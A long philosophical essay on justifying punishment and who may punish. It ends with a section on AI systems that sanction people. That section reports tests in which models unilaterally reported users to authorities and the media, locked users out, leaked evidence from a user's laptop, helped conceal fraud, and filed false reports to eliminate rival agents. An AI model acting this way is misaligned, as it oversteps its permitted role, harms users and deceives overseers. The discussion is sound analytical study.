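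Von Hirsch's account may be the most sensible one of what ordinary courts do, but it gives up much of the retributive position. Nora deserves censure, and the court can give her that before the boats leave. Her six months in prison would give nobody a prudential reason to do anything, so it is hard to see why, on his view, she should serve them. He could reply that the state imposes censure and hard treatment together and should not separate them in particular cases. But he would then need Rawls's distinction between justifying a rule and applying it, and would face the difficulties with that distinction.

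### Free will

All these accounts assume that people are responsible for what they do. Pereboom and Caruso, who would replace punishment with quarantine, deny this. They argue that determinism, luck or chance produces everything people do, so nobody is to blame in the way desert requires. Clark, in *Against Retribution*, uses this argument against Moore. Moore accepts that human behaviour has natural causes, many of them outside the offender's control, yet he tells readers to dismiss their sympathy for disadvantaged offenders as "moral hallucinations". Clark thinks the sympathy is a response to something real, because people who learn that a violent man's father beat him daily see part of the reason he became violent.

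One answer is that an action can have causes without being compelled. Nobody forced Nora to take the generator, she understood what she was doing, and she would have left it alone if she had seen a guard. Most people think this is enough for responsibility. Strawson gave a deeper version of this answer, arguing that holding people responsible consists in being prone to resentment and indignation when they do wrong. People set these attitudes aside when they deal with very young children or adults with severe mental disabilities, because such people cannot take part in ordinary relationships. Determinism would not give anyone a reason to treat all adults like that.

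Strawson's argument defends blame better than it defends the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Someone can resent Frank for the burglary and still doubt that people deserve a year in a cell when their characters have causes they never chose. The sceptic can accept the resentment and dispute only whether the year in a cell is deserved.

Retributivists also reply that only desert can give innocent people unconditional protection against punishment. That would make it regrettable if nobody deserved anything, but it is not evidence that anybody does.

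The consequentialist Adam Kolber raises a related worry about certainty. If a punishment is justified only when five separate claims are true, such as claims about free will, the value of deserved suffering and the role of the state, then someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, independently of the others, should be only 59 per cent sure of all five. Courts acquit defendants on much less doubt than that. *Humility, Not Doubt* objects that Kolber makes a kind of category mistake by attaching mathematical levels of confidence to moral claims. The percentages may well be spurious, but the worry does not depend on them. Most retributivists agree that punishing someone who does not deserve it is a serious wrong, so they should care how likely they are to be doing it, whether the doubt is about the evidence or about free will.

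### From deserving to suffer to the state's right to inflict it

Even if wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it does not follow that anyone should make them suffer. Rosebury breaks Moore's argument about an offender into three steps: the offender is morally responsible for a serious crime, people responsible for serious crimes deserve affliction by the state, and the state ought to give them what they deserve. The first step describes what someone did, while the other two concern what someone else should do to him. Rosebury thinks Moore passes over this difference by using "desert" for both.

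The word "deserve" has several uses. Moore says that a novelist who works hard deserves control over who may copy her book. That may mean only that the law gives her copyright, or that a society does well to have such a law. Neither claim requires judging her moral merit. People may also say that Nora deserves six months simply because that is the announced penalty, and someone who justifies punishment only by its purposes can agree. Moore needs the stronger claim that Nora would deserve to suffer even if there were no law and no court.

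If moral desert is a reason for the state to punish, the state has a reason to punish a great many wrongs. A man who cruelly abandons a dying friend may deserve to suffer more than Nora does, but hardly anyone would want to prosecute him. Moore accepts that any moral wrong gives the state some reason to punish, but he holds that in minor cases the value of pluralism, tolerance and people's freedom to run their own lives can outweigh it. This implies that the state has a reason to punish the disloyal friend, but a stronger reason not to. Duff holds instead that the criminal law deals only with public wrongs, those that properly concern the whole political community. His answer seems closer to what most people believe, but it means that desert gives the state a reason to punish only when a wrong is public, and something other than desert has to settle which wrongs are public.

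In *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Kelly (2018) argues that courts do not and should not distribute punishment by moral desert. The standards of criminal liability are general, and they depend partly on how urgently a society wants to reduce each type of crime, which is unrelated to the character of a particular offender. She adds that claims about desert are especially doubtful where disadvantaged groups are more likely to face punishment. If the police search poor teenagers for drugs and leave university students alone, the teenagers they arrest may each be guilty, but the pattern of punishment does not follow guilt. A retributivist can consistently agree that this is unjust and answer that the remedy is to police the students too, but a society that is not going to do so still has to decide what to do with the teenagers.

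### Where retributive feelings come from

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene makes a different kind of objection, based on evolution. He argues that people have retributive feelings because those feelings helped their ancestors to cooperate. A group whose members stayed angry with cheats even when it was inconvenient would have had fewer cheats. If that is the whole explanation, people would feel that cheats deserve to suffer whether or not that is true, and they would be right only by coincidence.

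This argument is against Moore's third premise. He thinks desert helps to cause people's judgments about desert, as protons help to cause a physicist's observations. Greene offers an explanation of those judgments that doesn't need desert.

The philosopher Guy Kahane replies that the argument would discredit too many beliefs. Evolution also explains why people dislike pain, love their children and value cooperation. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that murderers deserve punishment, it should equally discredit the belief that suffering is bad. That would undermine consequentialists who rely on this belief as much as it undermines retributivists. Feeling pain shows a person at most that his own pain is bad, so a consequentialist who appeals to that experience instead of an evolved intuition must still defend the moral judgment that a stranger's pain matters just as much.

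Kahane's reply gives neither side an advantage and does not restore Moore's evidence. If both sides must find other support for their starting points, retributivists still face Hart's complaint, which Engen quotes, that they perform "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" by turning two evils, wickedness and suffering, into a good.

### What leads people to punish

Philosophers' reactions to invented murders may not be typical, so studies of how other people decide on punishments are useful. In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson asked people to sentence offenders and examined which features of the crimes affected the sentences. Someone who wants to give offenders what they deserve should respond to how serious and how morally offensive the crime was. Someone who wants to deter crime should also care how often the police detect it. If the police catch only half as many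 embezzlers as before, sentences must be about twice as long to keep the average embezzler's expected penalty the same.

In the first study, the sentences that 336 participants gave depended heavily on how serious and how morally wrong the offence was, and hardly at all on how common it was or how likely it was to be detected. A second study, of 329 people, supported the same account. In a third, 351 people said they strongly supported deterrence, but the sentences they gave seemed to follow desert alone.

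The participants' harsher sentences for more serious crimes are weaker evidence of a retributive motive than they seem. Preventing murder matters more than preventing theft, so someone who punished only to prevent crime would also threaten murderers with harsher sentences than thieves. The participants' indifference to how likely a crime was to be detected is harder to explain by the purposes of punishment. They may not have known how detection affects deterrence, but in that case they were still not sentencing in order to deter.

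Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr tried to isolate the retributive motive in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014). In most experiments of this kind, people can pay to reduce the earnings of a player who has broken a norm of fair treatment. The cheat learns that someone objected, so the punishment might be meant to deter him from cheating again. Crockett and colleagues therefore included punishments that the cheat would never find out about. Hidden fines cannot deter anyone, but victims often paid to impose them, and so did observers whom the cheat had not harmed. People who said they wanted to deter cheating did punish in ways that could deter it, but how strongly people said they wanted retribution did not predict how much they punished in secret.

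The hidden fines resemble Nora's secret sentence on a smaller scale, and they show that many people will give up their own money for a punishment that can do no good. Some may have punished out of habit, since offenders outside laboratories usually notice when someone punishes them. Even so, the two experiments support Moore's second premise, that people respond to wrongs in a way that the effects of punishment do not explain.

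The experiments do not support Moore's conclusion, because a motive can be common and still be a bad reason. Most people in 1800 would have agreed with Dolinko's two men. Greene's theory also predicts that people will punish when there is nothing to gain, so the results do not favour Moore's view over Greene's. Even a legislator who rejects desert could use the results. Robinson and Darley have argued that people are less willing to obey a criminal law that departs far from their sense of justice. If so, sentences that match what people think offenders deserve may prevent more crime than sentences designed purely to deter, whether or not anyone actually deserves punishment.

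### Deserved suffering as an end

The American legal philosopher Mitchell Berman argued in 2011 that some recent versions of retributivism have become consequentialist theories. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes Moore, for example, as saying that punishing the guilty "achieves something good", namely justice. If that is the reason to punish, then punishment is a means to an end, and its justification appeals to a purpose, though an unusual one.

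Such a retributivist has to apply the same three tests as Bentham. Prison easily passes the effectiveness test, since locking Nora up reliably makes her suffer. The net benefit test is harder. Her six months would cost money that could pay for a nurse, so the retributivist has to say how much of other people's health a thief's deserved suffering is worth. Bentham compared pains with other pains, but nobody has proposed a convincing way to compare deserved suffering with health. "Some reason to punish" may therefore mean a reason that almost any expense outweighs.

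The same kind of calculation applies to the town that could lower its standard of proof, which would convict 30 more guilty people and 20 more innocent ones each year. Moore observes that a retributivist might regard the escape of a guilty person as exactly as bad as the punishment of an innocent one. The change would then improve justice, by 30 to 20, even if it prevented no crime. Moore says that a retributivist may instead think, as most people do, that punishing the innocent is worse. If it is ten times as bad, the change would make justice worse, by 200 to 30. In both cases, the protection of innocent people depends on how the two errors are weighed against each other, unless the retributivist adds a side constraint, as Hart did.

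Berman's point also shows why the constrained purposive view must exclude ends that are good only because someone deserves them. Otherwise Moore could accept that only good ends give reasons to punish.

Retributivists can avoid purposive reasoning by treating desert as the source of a duty rather than as a good to increase. Suppose the last murderer in prison on Kant's island knows where two other murderers are hiding, and will tell the islanders only if they let him go. Someone who wants as many murderers as possible to get what they deserve should accept the offer. Kant's islanders must refuse it, because they have a duty to execute the man they hold.

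## Who may punish and who sets the ends

Suppose a fisherman slips into the prison on the night before Kant's islanders leave and hangs the last murderer. The murderer gets what Kant thought he deserved, but desert alone does not explain why the fisherman would be entitled to execute him.

People who justify punishment by its purposes alone have the same difficulty with a householder who locks a burglar in his cellar. Suppose the householder, Walter, has film of Dean climbing out of his window with a television, and Dean admits the burglary. Any local court would have sent Dean to prison for six months, so Walter, who claims to act for the neighbourhood, keeps him for six months in a room as decent as a prison cell. Burglaries fall as much as they would have if Dean had gone to prison.

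Walter has punished the right person, by the right amount and with good effects, yet most people would want the police to arrest him. In *Justifying Public Justice*, Yusari Khaliliyeh (2021) separates what could justify punishing Dean from who should have the power to do it. English law gives private people a little of that power. Walter could have arrested Dean if no police officer was available and Dean might otherwise have fled. He could also have begun a private prosecution, though public prosecutors could have taken it over and dropped it. But he could not have sentenced Dean or carried out the sentence.

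### A natural right to punish

Under the English philosopher John Locke's theory, Walter would have been entitled to punish Dean if they had lived without a government. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a "state of nature" in which people have no common ruler but a moral law still forbids them to harm one another. Locke argued that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that because nobody has authority over anyone else, whatever one person may do to enforce it, everyone may do. A passing stranger could therefore have punished Dean too. Only the victim may demand compensation, which is why Locke thought a government could pardon an offender but could not cancel what he owed his victim.

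Locke's reasons for punishing were the purposes it serves. He held that one person may lawfully harm another only for reparation or restraint. He thought a punishment should be severe enough to make the offence "an ill bargain", bring the offender to repent, and frighten others. Locke called such punishments proportionate, but they are proportionate to what is needed to deter people, so they could be very severe for theft where thieves are seldom caught.

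He expected readers to find this right strange, so he asked them how a state can punish a foreigner. In his view, a visitor who steals in France owes the French legislature no obedience. If the French may punish him anyway, they must be using a power that people have without any legislature. One could answer that a tourist accepts French law by choosing to visit, but this answer doesn't cover a sailor shipwrecked off Brittany.

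Locke admitted that people are too harsh when they judge their own cases and too careless about other people's. The state of nature also lacks a known law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out sentences. People therefore form political societies, and in doing so they "wholly" give up the power to punish. On this view, Walter used a power that no longer belonged to him.

But Walter may never have given it up. Locke held that nobody can be put under another person's political power without his own consent, and nobody asked for Walter's. Locke also says that people surrender their private judgment of offences when they can appeal to a magistrate. If the police never come to Walter's street, it is unclear whether he has anyone to appeal to.

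Mendlow contrasts Locke's claim with a weaker one by the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who holds that the right to punish belongs only to those the offender has wronged, including the political community. This view excludes the passing stranger but not Walter, whose house Dean burgled. It may also allow Dean to be punished twice for one burglary.

### Giving the power to whoever uses it best

Tadros holds that the authority to punish belongs to whoever best serves the aims of punishment while respecting limits such as accuracy and proportionality. Yusari Khaliliyeh defends this kind of view, which he calls instrumentalism. On this account, officials may punish because they usually do it better than anyone else and with less harm to other things people value, not because they have a special moral quality.

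If only private people enforced the criminal law, much of it would go unenforced. Someone who tracks down a drunk driver bears the whole burden, while strangers get most of the benefit. Poor or frightened victims would have nobody to act for them, and people who took on the work would have less time for their own lives. Letting private people punish alongside the state would avoid some of these problems but create others. Several people might pursue the same burglar, equally guilty burglars might get very different punishments, and a burglar's brothers might treat his imprisonment as an attack and retaliate. Retributivists can accept this reasoning too, because a system run by officials probably gives more wrongdoers what they deserve.

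These are reasons for having a rule against private punishment, and they do not show that Walter did anything wrong. Yusari Khaliliyeh accepts this. Such a rule exists because most people would punish badly, and he argues that it gives someone who can reliably do better without it no reason to obey. Being right by luck is not enough, because a man who locks up a burglar on a hunch exposes him to a risk nobody could justify, even if the hunch is correct. But Walter had the film and the confession, and he knew the usual sentence, so on this view he may have acted permissibly.

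Yusari Khaliliyeh nevertheless thinks a court may convict Walter. Suppose acquitting him would encourage ten imitators, eight of whom would confine the wrong person or go too far. Convicting him would then prevent eight serious wrongs. Walter has a right not to be punished for something that was not wrong, but Khaliliyeh thinks this right can be overridden in such a case, especially because Walter could easily have left Dean alone.

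Convicting Walter on these grounds is uncomfortably close to framing an innocent man to prevent a riot, as the sheriff does in the familiar example. The cases differ because Walter knowingly broke a published law and the court need not lie about what he did. But a conviction also condemns him as a wrongdoer, which is false if he did no wrong. It may be more natural to conclude that taking the power to punish was itself wrong, but then something other than results must explain why.

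Instrumentalism also makes the state's authority depend on how well the state performs. Yusari Khaliliyeh says that officials who were terrible at punishing should not punish anybody, even people they would happen to punish rightly. In a country where burglars routinely bribe the judges, the power to punish might pass to Walter.

### Private judgment

The legal philosopher Alon Harel denies that Walter could ever earn the power in this way. In *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions* (2008), he argues that a private punisher relies on her own judgment about how to respond to a crime, not on the state's. The state made the prohibition that Dean broke, so the state must judge what the breach calls for. Even if Walter chooses the sentence a court would have chosen, the six months express only his opinion. The state may not approve that sentence either, because doing so would give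 his opinion too much weight.

Harel allows that other agents might justly inflict criminal sanctions if they or the state were radically different. But finding out that Walter can do it more cheaply would not be enough.

The argument is incomplete without an explanation of why Walter's opinion should count for so little when it is correct. The best explanation is probably that Walter and Dean are equals. Dean may have his own view of what a burglary calls for, and neither has any standing claim to impose his view on the other. Writers in Kant's tradition go further and hold that vigilantes always act wrongly, because they exercise private coercion.

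Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, apply a similar argument to private prisons. They hold that private guards can conform to the state's orders but cannot execute them, so the confinement does not condemn the crime. This is harder to accept, because the court has already condemned the prisoner in public, and a guard who works for a company can follow the sentence as faithfully as one who works for the government. *Punishment, Schpunishment* (2015), a reply to Harel, argues that private agents can realise the features he reserves for public ones. It adds that even if only public wardens can punish, it is unclear why a society should have a duty to punish, all things considered. If private prisons halved reoffending, for example, a society might reasonably choose them even if they did not punish in Harel's sense.

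None of this helps Walter, because no court had condemned Dean and Walter had no sentence to follow. Harel's argument is much more convincing against vigilantes than against contractors.

### Standing

Duff objects that Dean does not have to answer to Walter for the crime. A woman who scolds a colleague for forgetting his wife's birthday may be right about what he did, but he can reply that it is none of her business. She lacks standing, meaning she is not entitled to call him to account.

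The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this applies to crime. In a civil case, the victim decides whether to sue, and the dispute remains between her and the defendant. In a criminal case, the whole political community brings the charge, because the defendant must answer to all its members for what he did. Walter may therefore reproach Dean and sue him for the television, but cannot hold him to account on everyone's behalf. According to Yusari Khaliliyeh, Duff concludes that a vigilante wrongs even a guilty offender, because the vigilante cannot give him what he deserves.

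An agent can be good at reducing crime and still lack standing. Duff has argued that a community may lose its standing to judge people it has treated very unjustly. Suppose a state denied Dean schooling and work for years because of his religion. Its courts might still be the best available means of preventing burglary, which would satisfy an instrumentalist. But Dean could fairly ask what entitles them to tell him to respect other people.

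Standing matters most for condemnation. Anyone who sees Dean climbing through a window may pull him back out, because they can stop the burglary without calling him to account for it.

### What legislation adds to an end

Walter both carried out a sentence and decided that fewer burglaries in his street were worth six months of Dean's life. Rawls gave the choice of ends to legislators and the particular case to judges, but Walter took on both roles.

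Somebody has to decide how much weight to give an offender's suffering, because research cannot settle the question. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that whoever holds supreme power must govern by "established standing laws, promulgated and known to the people", with upright judges to apply them. Modern legal systems usually add further protections, all of which tend to improve results.

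| Feature | How it improves results |
|---|---|
| Publication in advance | People who know the penalty can avoid it, and it can deter them |
| Generality | Lawmakers who must obey a rule themselves have a reason not to make it savage |
| A hearing | The accused may know facts that the accuser does not |
| Appeal | A second court can correct the first one's mistakes |
| Repeal | A society can drop an aim that has turned out badly |
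| Influence over lawmakers | People can object to a burden before it falls on them |

We can test whether any of these also matters independently by imagining a governor so wise and kind that she always chooses the aims and sentences that the best possible legislature and courts would have chosen. Locke would have distrusted the example, because he thought an absolute monarch was worse than the state of nature, where someone who judges badly must at least answer for it to everyone else. But if the governor makes no mistakes, appeal and repeal seem to lose most of their point.

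Publishing rules and penalties in advance still has some value. Suppose the governor fines a woman under a sensible rule that nobody knew about, then announces the fine to deter others. The woman can object that she had no fair chance to avoid it. Dean has a weaker complaint if the penalty for burglary was secret, since he knew burglary was wrong, but he could say he did not know what he was risking.

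Generality also matters independently of results. If Dean goes to prison and an equally guilty burglar goes home because punishing him would deter nobody, Dean has a complaint about unequal treatment even if both decisions have the best results. But generality is not enough to make a law good, since a law against blasphemy can apply to everyone and still be bad.

On Duff's view, Dean should have a hearing even though the governor would learn nothing from it, because someone who calls a person to account has to let him answer. This argument is persuasive when the state is about to condemn someone, but less so for a parking ticket. Fair procedures may also have good effects besides helping to find the truth. Yusari Khaliliyeh cites research in which people who thought the police acted justly tended to be less supportive of private violence.

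Influence over lawmakers is the most disputed feature. An instrumentalist can say that there is a correct weight for Dean's suffering, that the governor knows it, and that a vote could only replace it with a worse one. The opposing view extends Harel's complaint about Walter. If one person's values determine what everyone may be punished for, the rest are subject to her private judgment, however good it is. This objection seems stronger the more a decision depends on values that reasonable people dispute and the less on facts that an expert could know better.

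Even so, a state's right to punish someone cannot depend on having given that person a say, or it could never rightly punish Locke's foreign visitor. A vote also doesn't make an aim good, since a majority can vote for the blasphemy law. A fair say may give people a reason to put up with an aim they opposed, but not a reason to think it is right.

### Families, clubs and firms

Many sanctions enforce rules that no legislature made. Suppose a chess club suspends a member for cheating. He agreed to its rules when he joined, which helps explain why the club may suspend him but may not fine a stranger who cheats at chess in the park. Harel's argument does not apply, because the member broke the club's rule and not the state's.

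The right to leave also limits how severe the club can be. If membership is worth 5 units to a member and resigning would end the matter, no sanction can leave him much more than 5 units worse off, because he would resign first. This protects him even if the committee knows nothing about proportionality. Consent alone protects him less, since he may have signed the rules without reading them. Even a signed rule allowing the committee to lock up cheats would not entitle it to do so, just as winning at cards does not entitle someone to enslave the loser.

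Children have neither protection, because they did not agree to join their families and cannot leave. Harel imagines a community that transfers the power to punish children from their parents, who may be too soft, to their nearest neighbours. He suspects that many people would find this preposterous even if the neighbours judged more fairly, because they think the power belongs to parents. An instrumentalist might reply that children learn more from people who love them. Harel also mentions another explanation, which is that the power to command comes with a duty to care. That would explain why a mother may ground her own son but not the boy next door. It would also limit what she may do to her son, because punishing him only to frighten his sisters would hardly count as caring for him.

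Firms are harder to classify. An employee signs a contract and may resign, but resigning can be ruinous if there is only one employer in town. A court might fine a worker £200 for stealing tools, while the firm might dismiss them from a job worth £30,000 a year. Being free to resign doesn't keep that sanction small, so workers need other protections, such as written rules, a chance to reply, and an appeal to someone other than the manager who dismissed them. These protections matter most in states, because states can imprison people, most citizens never agreed to join, and emigrating is usually much harder than changing jobs.

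## What AI systems do when they sanction

Some clubs, firms and states now leave part of their rule enforcement to AI systems. Many of these are language models, such as chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. When developers also let a model send emails, run programs or spend money, they call it an agent. An agent with access to email can contact the police as well as customers.

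In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) asked whether machines should sometimes sanction people. They use "sanction" broadly, for anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, so chatbots already sanction people when they challenge a request. They list four light forms: explaining what appropriate language looks like, telling the user off, refusing to answer, and sending the user an upvote or downvote. An artificial teacher would need some of these to keep order in a class. Their main worry is legitimacy. A government could require every chatbot to rebuke impolite people, which they think would be rather dystopian in a liberal democracy, so they want a robust system for deciding what machines may sanction.

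### Kinds of corrective action

AI systems can also take heavier corrective action, meaning steps to stop, reverse or discourage conduct that they or their operators judge wrong.

| Action | Usual purpose | Is it punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | To avoid helping with harm | No |
| Rebuking a user | To say that a request is wrong | It condemns, but adds no hard treatment |
| Ending a conversation | To stop abuse or repeated harmful requests | Usually not |
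| Restricting an account | To prevent further misuse | Only if someone means the loss as condemnation |
| Reporting to an authority | To let someone else investigate | No, but it may lead to punishment |
| Penalising another AI agent | To protect a shared system | Usually not |

Hoskins's test, whether a measure would still work if nobody minded it, sorts most of these cases. Refusing to explain how to poison a neighbour works just as well if the user doesn't mind the refusal. Closing a spammer's account stops the spam from that account even if he never wanted to keep the account. But a suspension looks like punishment if a company sets it at thirty days for racist abuse, would have made it sixty for worse abuse, and keeps it in place after the user has apologised and plainly will not do it again.

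If the company wrote the rule and the model only applies it, the company is the punisher. The company claims the authority to punish, and the model's words express the company's condemnation of the user, whether or not the model has any attitude of its own. A model that invents a penalty nobody asked for is closer to Walter, who locked the burglar in his house.

Preventive measures can be severe. A user who loses an account with ten years of work in it may be worse off than someone who pays a fine, so the tests of effectiveness, necessity and net benefit apply to preventive measures as well as to punishments.

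### Models that report people unasked

In May 2025 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. The finding that attracted most attention, described in Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, was that in certain circumstances the model decided for itself to report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, law enforcement and the media. According to the system card, the model also locked users out of computer systems. The wrongdoing was fictional, and the testers had given the model more freedom to act than the standard version has.

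Other developers' models do this too. An informal test called SnitchBench gives models evidence of fraud and the means to send emails. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes the programmer Simon Willison's conclusion that "they pretty much all will" report it. The test's scoring instructions, which Willison reproduces, count only attempts to reach government agencies or the media, not messages to the company's own compliance office.

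*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* staged more varied misconduct and found that some model families report far more often than others. Models reported much more often when urged in their instructions to act morally, and less often when their task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure that gave them something else to do. Whether a model reports someone therefore depends partly on how an engineer set up the task, which is unrelated to what the person did.

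Models also fail in the opposite direction. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where an agent could protect a company's profits by suppressing evidence of fraud and harm. Most did so, although some firmly resisted. Cyber Magazine (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.5 helped to cover up a fraud in one run, although it had enough information to recognise it. In another run, it leaked the evidence to a lawyer from the user's own laptop while he was away. If two users did the same thing, a model might help one conceal it and report the other. The reported user could complain of unequal treatment, as could a burglar who is imprisoned while an equally guilty one goes free.

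The fraud in the test was real, which gives some reason to welcome the leak. But the model could have stayed out of the fraud by refusing, and the user could have answered a question or an objection. The leak was irreversible and used private information in a way that could put him at serious legal risk. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers among the failures found in leading models, alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

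### When the accusation is wrong

When researchers stage a scenario in which someone has actually committed misconduct, a model that reports it is accusing a guilty person. The results therefore measure how often models report guilty people, but not how often they would report innocent ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms could mean that most of a model's reports are false. Suppose a model handles 100,000 business tasks, of which 100 involve fraud. It reports 90 per cent of the frauds and 1 per cent of the honest tasks. That makes 90 correct reports and 999 false ones, so about 92 per cent of the people it reports have done nothing wrong. If its makers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, slightly more than half of its reports would still be false.

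Mistakes are likely because models have so little information about the situation. Leibo and colleagues point out that a chatbot lacks information about who its user is and why they are talking to it. A document that looks like a plan to bribe an official might belong to a training course. A regulator can investigate a mistaken report and drop it, but a newspaper may publish the accusation before investigating.

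The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how a learned rule can expose people to severe sanctions without imposing any itself. The tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. The model had learned from earlier claims, both correct and incorrect, and gave each new claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff then examined the highest-scoring claims without knowing why they had scored high.

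Being selected for a check is not a punishment, and in most systems it would be a minor nuisance. But the authority applied the benefit rules so strictly that parents who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's support, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, and many families fell into debt. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, since fraud investigators had also pursued all the clients of particular childcare agencies, and people had written and enforced the repayment rules.

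The model could lead the authority to check some groups far more often than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families make mistakes equally often, in 5 per cent of claims. If the authority checks 40 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of the other, about 20 families in the first group and two in the second will lose their benefits. All these families made mistakes, so an inspector who looked only at individual cases would find nothing wrong with the selection. Kelly's objection to policing poor teenagers more heavily than students applies here too, and the severe repayments made the unequal checking far more harmful.

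### Paying to penalise other agents

AI systems also sanction one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would give up their own resources to sanction others, as the people in Crockett's experiment did. Seven agents running on the same model played a 15-round game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Each agent therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, even though they all earned more if everyone contributed than if no one did.

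The agents could choose a group whose members had another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and penalties. Each token spent gave another member one token or took three away. In an earlier experiment of the same design, people punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios of 0.06 or less, yet none of their agents was a persistent free-rider. The agents kept cooperation going mainly through rewards.

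Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. With o1-mini, 69 per cent of agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less. The version of o3-mini that reasoned most had the highest ratio of punishment to reward, at 0.88, and earned only 37 tokens a round. Its agents would have earned 40 by contributing nothing and penalising nobody. Each penalty destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so it has to produce a good deal of cooperation to be worthwhile.

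Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the particular scores are of limited use today. But the experiment shows that agents can maintain a rule without much punishment, and that more punishment doesn't necessarily make a group better off.

### False reports as a weapon

Penalties are more dangerous when an agent can profit from them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulations in which agents could report one another for breaking rules. In the first, agents wrote social media posts to sell products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users voted for the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake that they could empty by overfishing. The agents received rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards.

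Half of the agents were bad. In the main version of the experiment, Ye and Steinhardt made them by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on bad advice and insecure code. They didn't train the agents to cheat in these settings, but earlier research had found that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents ran on the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code instead.

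At first, the system removed any agent named in a report, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed a much higher proportion of false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

This may be because a marketing agent gains when any competitor disappears, honest or not, while an agent at the lake gains most from removing whoever is taking too many fish, so even the bad agents' reports there were mostly accurate. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. In a separate version, Ye and Steinhardt told some agents to win at all costs. Those agents filed so many false reports at the lake that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

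Another language model classified which agents had actually broken a rule, and a more expensive model agreed with it about 81 to 89 per cent of the time. The cheaper model tended to miss violations, so some of the reports it labelled false may have been true. But the same model checked the reports of both good and bad agents.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make the system harder to abuse. Having a small model check every report helped, but an agent could keep filing false reports at no cost to itself. Removing any agent whose report failed the check deterred some abuse, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The best general solution was to keep a reliability score for each agent. In the simple version, an agent with *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones has a score of

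(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts with a score of two-thirds. When it reports another agent, its score is added to a total for that target, and the checker investigates once the total reaches two-thirds. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger an investigation, but agents that have filed many false reports need others to support them.

Under the simple score, an agent can offset false reports with true ones, so Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as three, the second counts as six and the third as nine.

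| Reports filed | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 accurate, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 accurate, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 accurate, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Six agents with five accurate and five false reports each would have to report the same target to trigger a check. Honest mistakes are easier to recover from. An agent needs six accurate reports to get back to two-thirds after one false report, and 18 after two.

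The best system wrongly removed half as many good agents as the original rule did, while correctly removing bad agents at the same rate. The next table compares the rules when the bad agents were the fine-tuned ones. A score of 1 means a rule was no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
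| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters who fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

No rule was always best, but the escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing unsuccessful reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots. Ye and Steinhardt also warn that a sophisticated agent might attack the checker, a case their experiments did not cover.

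These scores measure whether a system removes the right agents, not whether removal is a suitable penalty. An agent counted as bad if it broke any rule even once, so removing an agent for one exaggerated advertisement scored the same as removing one for fraud in every round. If agents respond to penalties, Bentham's argument for punishing robbery less than murder applies to them too.

### Whether anyone can punish an AI

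Removing an agent from a market is prevention, because it protects the market whether or not the agent minds. Engineers say they "punish" a model when they lower its score during training, but they are adjusting it without condemning it. It is less clear whether anyone could punish an AI system in the full sense.

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin a week to buy things online for an art exhibition. It had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use this case to introduce the question of whether criminal law could punish an AI itself. They focus on harms for which no developer, owner or user is criminally to blame.

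Abbott and Sarch argue that the principles of criminal law do not rule out punishing AI systems. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds apart from those of their members. On the theory they adopt, people are culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests. A driving program that could take pedestrians' safety into account, but drove as if their safety did not matter, might meet that standard. A court could even say the program intended to hit someone if it kept adjusting the car's course to make a collision more likely.

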